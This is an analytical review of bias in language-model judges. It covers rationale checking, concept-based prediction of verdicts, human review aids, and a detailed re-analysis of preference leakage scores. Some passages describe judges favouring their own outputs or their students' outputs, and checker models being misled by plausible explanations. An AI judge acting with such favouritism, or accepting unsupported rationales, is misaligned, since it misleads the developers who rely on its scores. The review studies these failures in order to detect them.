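Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The reported drift of 0.75 to 0.81 after adding labels implies a cosine between −0.50 and −0.62. Such negative values are implausible because two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should have much in common. The padding and tone tests gave drifts of 0.08 to 0.28, or cosines of 0.84 to 0.44, which are far more plausible. If the researchers forgot to divide by two in the label test, the cosines would be 0.25 to 0.19, but readers can't confirm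 this from the paper. The claim that judges largely rewrote their explanations in response to labels should not be relied on until someone repeats the measurement.

The study gives no confidence intervals, doesn't repeat its experiments with different random seeds and doesn't measure the added cost. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error is about three points either way, which alone can't explain the main gap. The bigger uncertainty is whether the result applies to larger judges, reasoning judges or tasks other than summarisation. Proof-Before-Preference is worth trying where a judge compares documents that it can quote, provided the developer also includes pairs with a known winner.

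### Predicting the judge's verdicts from outside

A judge's rationale describes a single verdict. A developer who also wants to know what the judge rewards across thousands of verdicts can study that without relying on the judge's own explanations.

*Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) automates this. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads batches of questions with their chosen and rejected answers and proposes concepts that might explain the choices, such as clarity or source reliability. The system merges duplicates and defines each concept. Gemini then compares the two answers to each question on every relevant concept, giving 1 if the first is better, −1 if the second is better and 0 if they are equal.

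A logistic regression uses these values to predict which answer the judge will prefer:

*P*(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = Σⱼ (*b*ⱼ + *s*ⱼ) *x*ⱼ

Here *x*ⱼ is the value for concept *j*, *b*ⱼ is its weight in every domain, and *s*ⱼ is an adjustment for one domain, such as law or cooking. The fitting procedure penalises large weights and pushes many to zero, which leaves fewer to read. If the combined weight for clarity is 0.1 and the two answers are equal on everything else, an advantage in clarity raises the first answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 52.5%.

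The researchers applied this method to people's preferences, two reward models and nine judge set-ups based on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 800 examples from each of eight domains, half for finding concepts and half for fitting and testing the regression. Most of the human preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Overflow.

The regression predicted 78 to 85% of the judges' verdicts, and 78 to 83% in domains it hadn't been fitted on. It predicted only about 66% of the human preferences, but the best model judge did no better. Accuracy and factuality had considerable weight in GPT-4o's verdicts but none in the human preferences, which favoured clarity, authority and confidence. Calderon and colleagues suggest that ordinary readers reward an answer that sounds expert because they can't easily check whether it is.

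They then tested whether the concepts could predict what a judge would prefer. They told another model to write answers with the judge's four highest-weighted concepts in mind, and had the judge compare these with ordinary answers. As a control, they did the same with four random concepts. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-4o-mini's answers won 86% of comparisons when written with the top concepts and 65% when written with random ones, counting ties as half a win. With GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 69% and 59%.

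The weights can also help with pairs where a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. For these pairs, the researchers asked the judge which answer better followed the concepts that people weighted more heavily than the judge did. The judge's agreement with people rose by 4 to 11 points, compared with 2 to 5 points when the concepts were random.

### What the weights can't prove

Calderon and colleagues state that their method isn't causal. Suppose a judge prefers longer answers. Longer answers usually cover more, so the regression may give comprehensiveness a large weight even though coverage doesn't affect the judge's verdicts. If length isn't among the concepts, the weights won't reveal the mistake. Padding the answers with text that covers nothing new would help show whether the judge favors length or comprehensiveness.

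The experiment with guided answers comes closer to a causal test because it changes the answers. But a model told to be more comprehensive and authoritative will probably also change the length, structure and tone of its answers. The result shows that the instructions produce answers the judge prefers, but not which change caused the preference.

Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplies the concept values. If Gemini favors an answer overall, it may rate that answer higher on every concept, and the regression would then predict one model's general preference from another's. Six people checked the concept ratings, and about 85% of the time Gemini's matched the majority at least as well as an individual person's did. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. Gemini was also one of the judges in the study, and its verdicts were the easiest to predict, at 85% when it reasoned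 step by step. The figure for GPT-4o in the same mode was 83%, so any advantage from using the same model as both judge and concept rater was probably small.

A later project, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), starts from vector representations of the answers instead of asking a language model to propose concepts. It uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break each vector into a small number of active features. These features were much easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, an older statistical method, and predicted judges' preferences about as well. One feature separates answering a request from refusing it. The search therefore depends less on which concepts a language model happens to propose, but the features still only correlate with the judges' preferences.

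The weights are most useful for deciding what to test next. If a judge's rationales mostly cite accuracy but the regression gives more weight to confidence, the developer can test confidence by rewording a sample of answers to sound less confident without changing their claims. The regression mispredicts at least 15% of verdicts, so it can't replace a rationale when someone wants to contest an individual score.

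### Whether rationales help people catch errors

A checkable rationale helps only if the reader checks it. Most of the evidence comes from people reviewing a model's answers or fact-checks, which is similar but not identical to reviewing a judge's verdict.

The closest experiment is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They built a model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and rates whether a sentence is accurate. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, the model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people 80.6%. They ran the model 50 times per sentence and used the agreement between valid runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%.

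The researchers gave the human raters ten kinds of help with these difficult sentences. When raters saw the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the model too much and repeated its errors. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the model judged the easy sentences and these assisted raters judged the hard ones, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

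As raters gained experience, the quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested a verdict made the raters less accurate. A team that reviews a judge for months should therefore repeat this kind of test occasionally.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found no benefit from explanations in a small study of maths. They asked 19 students whether a model's answers to competition problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. The difference is about four of the 152 ratings in each condition, so it could easily be chance.

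The researchers also propose a measure of whether explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They divide the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without the explanation. They measure the reader's accuracy in each group when the explanation is shown, and average the four results. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if nearly all the answers are right, because accuracy is 1 in the two groups of right answers and 0 in the two groups of wrong ones. A developer could apply the same measure to a judge's verdicts and rationales.

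By this measure, with language models standing in for human readers, more accurate models didn't write explanations that were easier to check. Training on preference pairs sometimes made wrong answers harder to catch. Among wrong answers to school maths problems that readers had accepted without an explanation, the share they caught with one fell from 72% to 60% after such training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hid the mistakes. Rewording explanations or adding expressions of confidence didn't help consistently, but adding new information did, such as disagreements with the model's other attempts or fact-check results.

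Explanations helped in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the model's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and avoided its error 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With the model's explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, though people still failed to avoid more than half of the errors. Explanations may have worked better here than in fact-checking because an LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to test the argument.

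*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also supports giving people specific evidence. In a question-answering task, explanations that referred to evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. The model's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

These results favour showing reviewers the quotations first and hiding the judge's verdict until they have recorded their own decision. They can then read the verdict and reasoning and investigate any disagreement. Notes from Proof-Before-Preference suit this procedure because the judge writes them before it scores anything. The developer should still check whether the notes give away a preference, and should include some verdicts known to be wrong to measure how many the reviewers catch.

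### Using another model to check the reasons

People can't read every rationale, so a developer may ask a second model to do it. But that model can also accept an argument because it sounds good. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that accept images as well as text, using answers with and without explanations. Plausible explanations made the judges reject wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary ones. After calling an answer definitely incorrect, judges accepted it 36 to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the added explanation offered no support.

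*Beyond Accuracy* found a different problem in 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks where the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Elaborate accounts of the procedure made some models confidently reject more correct work, but didn't make the models miss more errors. A developer should therefore measure separately how often the checker accepts bad rationales and how often it rejects good ones, since a single accuracy figure can hide a shift towards either error.

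Checking a judge's reasons is more reliable when someone already knows the right one. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of hardware designs with known bugs. Of 1,309 correct detections, 94% cited the real defect. Weaker reviewers did much worse, and Llama 3.3 70B correctly explained only 41% of the buggy designs. A reviewer that rejects almost every design will reject most of the buggy ones without locating the bugs, so its verdicts will look better than its reasons.

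A developer can do the same with a judge by planting an error in an otherwise good answer and checking whether the judge names it in its rationale. The hardware study used two models to assess the explanations, a third to settle disagreements, and a person to review every explanation the models had marked as spurious. The person agreed with 48 of those 50 decisions. The study needed the extra checks because both original assessors favoured explanations from their own model family, by up to 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

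## How preference leakage arises and how to measure it

The assessors in the hardware study favoured explanations from their own model family. A judge can also favour a model from outside its family if that model was trained on the judge's answers.

### From data generator to judge

A student picks up its data generator's habits, such as opening with a one-line summary or ending with a tip, and a related judge may reward them. A classifier can detect these habits in the student's answers. Li and colleagues trained students on answers from three data generators, then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to identify which student wrote an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

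Their definition of preference leakage compares two judges scoring the same student:

E[*S*(*y*; *J*)] > E[*S*(*y*; *J*′)]

Here *S*(*y*; *J*) is judge *J*'s score for the student's answer *y*, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Judge *J* is related to the data generator, and *J*′ is an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality. The student's score counts as inflated if *J* gives its answers higher scores because of style, format or wording that the student learned from the data generator.

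In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Li and colleagues defined leakage more broadly, as any case where the data generator and the judge were related. GPT-4 grading a model trained on its outputs would have counted even if the score was exactly right. The later definition requires an effect on the score, which has to be measured.

The inequality is hard to test as written. A lenient judge gives every model higher marks, so *J* could give the student a higher score than *J*′ does without favouring that student. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this, because a judge can't give both students the win. Researchers also have no agreed way to show that two judges are equally capable, so in practice they use another strong model, or people, in place of *J*′.

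### Why the usual precautions don't help

Preference leakage resembles the more familiar problem of data leakage, in which test questions end up in the training data and the model scores well by remembering them. Developers can look for data leakage by searching the training data for the test questions, and avoid it by writing new ones. Neither precaution works against preference leakage, because the student may never have seen a test question and will format its answers to new questions in the same way.

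Self-preference is closer to preference leakage, since in both, a judge overrates text that resembles its own. A developer can prevent self-preference by not letting a model grade itself, which only requires knowing the two models' names. Preference leakage is harder to rule out because a student model usually has a different name from the model that generated its training data. The two often come from different companies, and few companies publish what they trained on.

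Asking the judge doesn't reliably reveal the connection either. Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which one came from a model trained on data that judge had generated. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 44.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers describe these results as close to guessing, but Llama's looks too low for that. It may have distinguished the answers but picked the wrong one.

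### Six students and three judges

To isolate the effect, Li and colleagues trained students that differed only in which model wrote their training answers. They randomly sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions, and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, which gave six students.

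The researchers started from the pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, because the published chat versions might already have learned from another company's model. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, since the web text used in pretraining can also contain answers written by language models.

The study compared students only with others built on the same base model. All three data generators judged every pair of students on two sets of questions, so each pair had two related judges and one unrelated judge. The relationship was the closest possible, since each related judge had itself generated one student's training data. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult questions and allows ties. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, allows no ties, and reduces the effect of answer length, so long answers are less likely to explain its results.

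### Working out the score

The preference leakage score combines four win rates. The paper's own example uses the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on AlpacaEval:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The score starts with how far each student's win rate under its own judge exceeds its average under the two judges:

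1. GPT-4o's student averages (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95%. Under GPT-4o it wins 55.1%, which is 19.9% above that average.
2. Gemini's student averages (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05%. Under Gemini it wins 63.2%, which is 16.9% above that average.
3. The score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

In general, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the two students' win rates, each under the student's own judge, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be each student's average win rate under the two judges. Then:

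*score* = ½ × [(*w*₁ / *m*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ / *m*₂ − 1)]

Each half of the formula compares one student's results under two judges. Checking only whether a judge ranks its own student first would confuse favouritism with quality. On AlpacaEval, Llama gave its Mistral student 39.7% of the wins against GPT-4o's student, while GPT-4o gave the same student 38.4% and Gemini gave it 34.2%. Llama's student was the weaker one according to all three judges, but Llama gave it the highest win rate. Awuni and colleagues make the same argument about family preference. In their data, on a scale where 0.5 means even support, the quality of the Qwen models added about 0.08 to Qwen's apparent preference for its own family. A quality effect of about the same size in the other direction hid Yi's preference for its family.

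### A shorter formula

When there are no ties, two win rates are enough. Let *a* be the first student's win rate under its own judge and *b* its win rate under the other judge. The second student wins whatever is left, 1 − *a* under the first judge and 1 − *b* under the second. The two halves of the formula become:

(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*) and (*a* − *b*) / (2 − *a* − *b*)

The two denominators add up to 2, so the mean of these fractions simplifies to:

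*score* = (*a* − *b*) / ((*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*))

In the example, *a* − *b* is 0.183 and the denominator is 0.919 × 1.081 = 0.993, which again gives 18.4%. If the students win equally often when the two judges' results are averaged, then *a* + *b* = 1, the denominator is 1, and the score is the gap between the win rates.

When one student is much stronger, the same gap between the judges produces a higher score because the weaker student's denominator is smaller. A gap of ten points gives a score of 10% if the stronger student's win rates under the two judges are 55% and 45%, 15.6% if they are 85% and 75%, and 27.8% if they are 95% and 85%. If a student wins every comparison under its own judge and 99% under the other, the score is about 50%, even though the judges disagree on only one comparison in a hundred. This is because the other student's win rate rises from 0 to 1%, which is a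 large relative gain.

This slightly affects the published results. On AlpacaEval, the gap for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini was 16.9 points, smaller than the 18.3 points in the worked example. But the score for this pair was higher, at 19.8%, because Gemini's student was clearly stronger than Llama's. Anyone reporting the score should therefore include *a* and *b*.

### The results

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made three more pairs. The table gives all the scores in per cent.

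| Data generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

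Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score, and both near-zero pairs include Llama. A negative score means that, on balance, students did slightly better under the other student's judge than under their own.

To check whether the choice of questions could explain the scores, the researchers ran a bootstrap test on the original three pairs, drawing 10,000 random samples with replacement from the 500 Arena-Hard questions and recalculating the score each time. The scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair were significantly above zero with both base models (*p* < 0.001). So were those for the Llama and Gemini pair, at *p* < 0.01 with Mistral and *p* < 0.001 with Qwen. The scores for the GPT-4o and Llama pair were not significantly above zero with either base model. The bootstrap table lists the score for Llama and Gemini with Mistral as 7.4%, but the main results list it as 13.1%,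 and the paper does not explain the difference.

When the researchers repeated the Mistral experiments three times, the scores had standard deviations of about one point or less. The paper doesn't specify whether the repeats included training new students, so chance variation between training runs may still affect the scores. Rewording the judging prompt made a bigger difference, raising the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, although all the clearly positive scores stayed clearly positive. Leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini also appeared when the researchers trained and tested a student, Qwen3 8B, in Chinese.

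### How ties raise the Arena-Hard scores

Arena-Hard scores are mostly higher than AlpacaEval scores for the same students. Much of the difference comes from how ties are counted, though Li and colleagues suggest that harder questions may be the reason. The published Arena-Hard scores follow from the published win rates only if a tie counts as a win for neither student. Ties made up between 27% and 52% of the verdicts, so counting them this way lowers the win rates and makes any gap between them proportionally larger.

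Counting each tie as half a win for both students, which also makes the shorter formula usable, gives these scores:

| Data generators and judges | Mistral: published | Mistral: ties as half | Qwen: published | Qwen: ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 17.7 | 37.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 5.9 | 25.4 | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 8.5 |

The average Arena-Hard score falls from 17% to 13%, the same as on AlpacaEval. The main finding holds, because the pairs with Gemini still have positive scores. But the score for GPT-4o and Llama with the Qwen students rises to 8.5%, so it is no longer close to zero on every test. Llama called a tie in 52% of cases and GPT-4o in 30%, and the published score mixes this difference with any favouritism.

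### A disagreement between two judges

A positive score shows that two judges disagree in the direction expected from favouritism, but not which of them is wrong. In the worked example, GPT-4o gave its student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The score is 18.4% whichever judge is wrong. If the student really had the better answer 55.1% of the time, Gemini's error accounts for the whole score. If the true figure was 36.8%, GPT-4o's error does, and if it was somewhere in between, both judges' errors contribute.

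The score also misses errors that the judges share. If both judges overrate the same student by ten points, *a* and *b* rise together and the gap between them doesn't change.

Llama, the unrelated third judge, provides a rough baseline. It gave GPT-4o's student 49.5% in the same comparison, 5.6 points less than GPT-4o did and 12.7 points more than Gemini did. Against that baseline, Gemini accounts for about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini.

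The result for Llama and Gemini is more lopsided. On AlpacaEval, Gemini gave Llama's Mistral student 22.6% of the wins and Llama gave it 39.5%, for a score of 19.8%. But GPT-4o, which had no connection with either student, gave Llama's student 43.1%, more than Llama did. The pattern was the same with Qwen students, where Llama's student got 26.2% from Gemini, 42.9% from Llama and 50.1% from GPT-4o. Compared with GPT-4o, Llama didn't favour its student, and the whole score comes from Gemini's verdicts. GPT-4o may have its own bias, though, so its agreement with Llama doesn't prove that Gemini is the biased judge.

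### What people preferred

People can serve as the unrelated judge. Li and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from AlpacaEval and had three trained annotators compare the Mistral students' answers. The annotators agreed with one another 78.6% of the time on average, and a majority vote decided each comparison. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first student named.

| Students compared | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
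|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0 | 58.4 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 72.1 |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0 | 46.0 | 17.1 | 39.0 |

On these questions, the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 18.2%, almost the same as on all 805. Comparing each judge with the human votes separates their contributions. GPT-4o gave its own student 5.4 points more than people did, and Gemini gave its own student 12.8 points more. When Gemini's student was compared with Llama's, Gemini gave its own student 18.9 points more than people did. Li and colleagues conclude that Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

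Even "least biased" may be too strong for Llama. It gave its student 3 points more than people did against Gemini's student, but 10 points less against GPT-4o's. In the second comparison, the two related judges gave GPT-4o's student win rates of 67.8% and 72.1%, both higher than the 62% people gave it. Because the judges nearly agreed, the leakage score was slightly negative, and a developer who saw only a score near zero might have concluded that both were accurate.

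The same human votes can be used to test one explanation for this pair's low scores. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues argued that GPT-4o generally favors Llama models and extends that preference to their students. They noted that GPT-4 had preferred a Llama model to various others in 79.5% of MT-Bench comparisons, while people had preferred it in 73.6%. A May 2025 revision left this explanation out of the main results. The human votes only partly support it. GPT-4o gave Llama's student 10 points more than people did when the rival was Gemini's student, but 6 points less when the rival was GPT-4o's own student.

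These results come from only 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval around the human figure of 53% runs from about 43% to 63%, so GPT-4o's excess of five or six points could easily be chance. Gemini's excess of 18.9 points is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Detecting a five-point error in a judge requires several hundred human comparisons, preferably concentrated on the pairs where the judges disagree.

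### Tests on newer models

All four data generators in the experiment date from 2024. No published study appears to have repeated it with models released in 2026, so nobody knows how large the score would be for current judges, or whether long reasoning before the verdict changes it.

Current judges can still favour their own work. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests from scientists to AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were both judges and candidates. The benchmark measures self-preference by taking the difference between a judge's average score for itself and its average for everyone else, then subtracting the same difference calculated from the other judges' scores. Suppose a judge gives itself 8 and the other candidates 6, while the other judges give it 7 and the other candidates 6.5. The excess is (8 − 6) − (7 − 6.5) = 1.5 points. The first subtraction removes the judge's strictness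 and the second removes the candidate's real quality. One of the judges was the strictest on the panel but markedly less strict with itself. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. These are examples of self-preference and family preference, but the same calculation would work for leakage if the candidate were the judge's student instead of the judge itself.

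*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of leakage, from a project to build a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback. The researchers set 200 aside for testing and trained Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,000, 2,000 or all 3,800 of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same family as the data generator, and GPT-6.1 Sol, an unrelated model, then scored the trained models' feedback on seven criteria such as correctness and safety. Both judges reasoned before scoring.

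The researchers expected that if Claude favoured students of Claude, its scores would rise relative to GPT's as the students trained on more Claude data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the correctness scores Claude gave the Qwen student went from 0.06 above GPT's to 0.17 above, but those it gave the Granite student went from 0.20 above to 0.15 above. Of the 14 changes across both students and all seven criteria, three were clearly in the predicted direction, six were clearly in the opposite direction, and five were too uncertain to call. No criterion showed the predicted change in both students, and the researchers concluded that the evidence didn't support a bias towards the source of the training data.

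This is weak evidence that leakage was absent. The smallest training set may already have taught the students Claude's style, in which case more data would have changed little. Claude gave both students higher correctness scores than GPT did at all three training sizes, but every student had learned from Claude, so the difference could be favouritism or general leniency. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote the reference answers for correctness and completeness, so either judge may have favoured answers that resembled Claude's. Separating these explanations would take at least one more student, trained on the same scenarios with feedback written by a GPT model, and expert grades for a sample of the answers.

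## What makes preference leakage stronger or weaker

In the main experiment by Li and colleagues, each student learned only from its data generator's answers, and the data generator was also one of its judges. In practice, the connection between judge and student is usually looser. The judge may be a newer version of the data generator, or it may have generated only a tenth of the student's training data. The researchers tested several looser connections, mostly with the Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. This pair had the highest average leakage score of all the Mistral pairs, so the tests show what weakens leakage when it is strong to begin with.

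### How closely the judge is related

The table gives preference leakage scores in per cent for different relationships between the judge and the data generator.

| Relationship | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
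| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The inheritance tests put an extra model between judge and student. GPT-4o's Mistral student wrote 30,000 answers, and a new Mistral student trained on those. The researchers did the same with Gemini's student. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the new students, whose fine-tuning data contained no text from either judge. Most of the leakage remained, whether the first student answered its old training prompts or new ones. On AlpacaEval, both inheritance scores were higher than the same-model score, but each condition had only one score, so the increase could be due to chance.

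A developer who traces a candidate's training data back one step can therefore miss the connection. If a small open model wrote the data, the developer also needs to know whose answers that model learned from.

In the family tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash still wrote the training data, but other models from the same families judged the student models. The average preference leakage score was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the models that wrote the data. It was 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to differences in architecture and training data.

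The older models were probably also worse judges, and that alone would lower the score. A judge that often guesses gives every student close to half the wins, which hides any favouritism. If both judges in the worked example on AlpacaEval had guessed on half of the pairs, the score would have dropped from 18.4% to about 9%.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that leakage can still be strong when the judge comes from a different series than the data generator. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so the researchers used Gemini 2.0 as the Gemini judge. The score for GPT and Gemini was 17.5%, close to the 18.4% found with the original judges on AlpacaEval. Only the Gemini judge had changed, and human votes had shown that Gemini 1.5 was the more biased of the two original judges. The 2.8% figure is therefore a poor reason to choose a newer model from the data generator's family as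 a judge.

### What the student learns from

Supervised fine-tuning on the data generator's answers, the method in the main experiment, gave the average score of 23.6%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on preference pairs, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, while a penalty keeps the student close to its starting point. In this test, the students first learned to follow instructions from data that Li and colleagues describe as human-written. GPT-4o or Gemini then picked the better of two sampled answers to each prompt, and the students trained on those choices. The average score fell to 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval.

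In-context learning doesn't change the student's parameters. The researchers put four of the data generator's answers in the student's prompt as examples. The average score was −2.7%, so there was no sign of leakage.

The researchers link the low DPO score to earlier findings that training on pairs reduces memorisation of training data. But the DPO students also learned from different material. GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the text used for fine-tuning, whereas in the DPO test they only chose between answers. The low score may therefore have little to do with DPO itself.

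This matters for projects such as Olmo 3 Think, where Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in the training pairs and later served as a judge. DPO on such pairs trains the student on a lot of the judge's writing, and the 5.2% figure doesn't cover that case.

Training on a judge's choices produced surprisingly little leakage, given that those choices are the most direct evidence of what the judge likes. This suggests that leakage occurs mainly through the data generator's writing. Four examples in a prompt also contain some of that writing, but the student apparently has much less opportunity to adopt its habits from them than from training on 30,000 answers.

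### How much of the data comes from one model

Developers often mix one model's answers with other data. To imitate this, Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples but took only 10, 30, 50 or 70% from the data generator. They filled the rest with human-written answers in one version and with answers from various other models in the other.

The preference leakage score rose with the share of data that came from the generator. The researchers describe this relationship as directly proportional, and they found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared. They conclude that even a small amount of synthetic data can cause leakage.

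The trend supports the advice to dilute the data, but it is weak evidence about small amounts. If the score is proportional to the share, a 10% share would give an average score of about 2.4%. That is close to the 2.3% that GPT-4o and Llama scored with the Qwen students on AlpacaEval, which the researchers treated as no clear leakage. An effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single experiment, but it could still matter on a leaderboard where the top candidates are a point or two apart.

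### Student size and language

Li and colleagues originally concluded that larger students caused more leakage, because Qwen 2.5 14B had higher scores than Mistral 7B. But the two models also came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference. They later trained 13 students from three families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and concluded that larger students caused less leakage.

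In each family, the smallest student scored higher than the largest. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score fell from 26.8% to 23.4% between the 1B and 8B Llama 3 students, from 31.1% to 27.9% between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 students, and from 31.8% to 25.6% for Qwen 3. But scores did not fall steadily with size. Qwen 2.5 3B, the middle of five sizes, had the highest score of all, 35.4%.

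The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as format, while larger ones can also learn rarer details. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Rewording the judging prompt changed one Arena-Hard score by ten points, which is more than the effect of model size. Every student scored at least 23%, so a developer can't count on avoiding leakage by choosing a large or small student.

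In the Chinese test with Qwen3 8B students, the average leakage score was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. The Arena-Hard score rose from 33.9% to 51.8%, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 17.4% to 12.3%. Leakage also occurs in Chinese, but these results don't show that it is worse than in English, because Arena-Hard's treatment of ties can raise its scores and the Chinese training instructions came from a different collection.

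### Which questions suffer most

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the benchmark questions by subject and then calculated a score for each group.

| Subject | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7 |
| Business | 16.5 |
| Daily life | 17.2 |
| Science | 17.3 |
| Writing | 21.0 |
| Other | 23.8 |
| Programming | 31.4 |

The paper first interprets these figures as showing that subjective questions cause more leakage, but ends the same paragraph by calling leakage "more significant in objective questions and dimensions". The low score for maths and the higher one for writing support the first statement, so the second looks like a slip.

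Programming doesn't fit either statement well. It had the highest score, and the researchers count it as subjective because a problem can have several good solutions. But a developer can run a program to see whether it works, which isn't true of an essay. A better explanation may be that programming answers leave a lot of room for a model's habits to show in the comments, layout and explanation around the code, and a judge that doesn't run the code may have trouble telling which program is correct. The benchmark could matter too, because Arena-Hard's way of counting ties would have raised the score if most of the programming questions came from it.

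For a developer, the useful distinction may be whether the judge can check the answer. A short maths result gives the judge something definite to compare, so style is less likely to decide the verdict. The same could be true of programming questions if the judge sees test results, though the study didn't cover that case.

The score varied much less across the qualities that judges cited in their rationales, from 27.9% for completeness to 32.4% for fairness. For factuality it was 29.2%, slightly higher than for clarity or richness of detail, although factuality is the most objective of the three. One rationale could also count towards several qualities. Even if the rationales were faithful, these figures would give little reason to place more trust in a verdict that the judge justified with an objective quality.

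### The leaderboard comparison

The experiments on trained students control what each one learned, but they can't show how much leakage affects published rankings. To estimate that, Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Among the 41 models on both leaderboards, they measured how many places higher certain models ranked on AlpacaEval than on LMArena.

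GPT-4 Preview, which was also the judge, ranked one place higher there than on LMArena. Three versions of Vicuna, which the researchers treat as GPT-4's students, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. The researchers conclude that preference leakage affected the rankings more than self-preference did.

The numbers are far too small to support that conclusion. The three Vicuna models gained four places in total, an average of 1.33. If one had gained one place fewer, the average would have been 1.00, the same as for GPT-4 Preview. The self-preference figure comes from a single model, and a strong model can gain few places because it already ranks near the top.

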